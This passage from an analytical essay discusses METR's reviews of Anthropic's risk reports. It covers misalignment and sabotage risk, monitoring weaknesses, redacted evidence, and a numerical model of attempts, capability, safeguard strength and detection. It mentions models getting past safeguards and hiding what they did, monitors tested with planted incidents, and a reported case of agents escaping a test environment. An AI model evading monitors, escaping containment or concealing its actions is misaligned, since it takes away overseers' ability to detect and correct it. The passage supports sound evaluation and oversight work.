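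Limited capability supports Claim 1 and part of Claim 4, and METR gave this kind of evidence the most weight. METR was much more critical of the tests and experience behind Claims 2 to 4. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

METR also doubted the safeguards behind Claims 5 and 6. The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside reader would therefore probably have overestimated s, d or both.

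METR accepted a low R mostly because c was low. Its review supports the claim that the risk was low in July, but not the claim that safeguards kept it low. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had also found in the spring that models' weaknesses partly explained why there had been no catastrophe.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions.

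In its earlier review of the February report's section on automated research, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. But it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. That evidence included a staff survey with too small a sample, and the summary had counted one missing answer as a "no".

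METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and a lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. The lack of reports is another argument from an empty record. It is more convincing alongside test results, since a company that automated its research internally might have good reasons not to announce it.

Reviewers with more access may still struggle to share what they learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive private data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment where another expert might disagree. Cotra argues that evaluators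 should publish enough for outsiders to form their own views, partly so that outsiders can tell which evaluators are good.

### What the claim can justify

A developer can sometimes decide whether to keep a safeguard without knowing why its record is empty. The invented developer's classifier prevents A × c × s serious cyberattacks a year, which could be anywhere from 0.04 to 7.84. If each attack does $10 million in damage, the minimum that counts as serious, the classifier saves between $400,000 and $78 million a year. If it costs $300,000 a year, including the value of the honest work it blocks, the developer should keep it whatever the true values are. If it costs $5 million, the developer has to narrow its estimates of A and c before it can decide.

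Loosening the classifier takes stronger evidence. Suppose the current version stops 98% of harms, and a looser one that blocks fewer honest users would stop 90%. Five times as many harms would get through. Expected serious incidents would rise from 0.16 to 0.8 a year if A and c are at their highest, but only from 0.001 to 0.005 if both are at their lowest. The developer needs a red-team test of the looser version and good evidence that either attempts or capability is low.

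The developer shouldn't plan to loosen the classifier to see whether incidents follow. Even if serious incidents then averaged 0.8 a year and 90% were detected, there would be a 49% chance of recording none in the first year. If 30% were detected, the chance would be 79%.

A near miss or a poor red-team result is enough reason for a developer to strengthen a safeguard if the model is capable and the possible harm is grave, even without evidence that anyone has been harmed. Gioino reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment again, and that OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months. If the invented developer's classifier stopped only 80% of harms, raising that to 98% would cut the number getting through by 90%, whatever the values of A and c.

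Releasing a more capable model, by contrast, can change all four factors at once. The new model may help attackers more, which raises c, and attract more of them, which raises A. It may also be better at getting past safeguards, which lowers s, and at hiding what it has done, which lowers d.

Suppose the old model faced 40 attempts a year, with c = 0.01, s = 0.98 and d = 0.9. We would expect 0.008 serious incidents a year. If the new model has c = 0.2, s = 0.9 and d = 0.45, we would expect 0.8 from the same number of attempts, a hundred times as many. The developer would still have a 70% chance of recording none in the first year. The developer could not predict the increase from the old model's clean record, and might not see it in the new model's record for some time.

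An argument that depends on models being weak also goes out of date quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured how long a task takes skilled humans when AI models have a 50% chance of completing it. On METR's mostly software tasks, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, the best models' task length would have nearly doubled between July 15, the date Anthropic's argument covers, and METR's review in October. Longer tasks don't translate directly into a higher c, but they are a good reason not to reuse July's estimate.

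There may be little margin. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Some evidence can carry over to a new model if the developer says in advance which models it covers. Anthropic argued in 2025 that its low estimate of sabotage risk also applied to future models within a specified scope (METR, 2025). A reviewer can check such a claim if the scope has measurable limits, such as a maximum score on tests of covert capability. A model that exceeds those limits needs a new uplift trial, more red-teaming and another check of whether the monitors catch planted incidents.

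The developer should do this work before its own staff start using the model, because several of the routes in Anthropic's argument begin inside the company. For misalignment, METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. A review at public release would have missed Model 2, because Anthropic intended to use it only internally.
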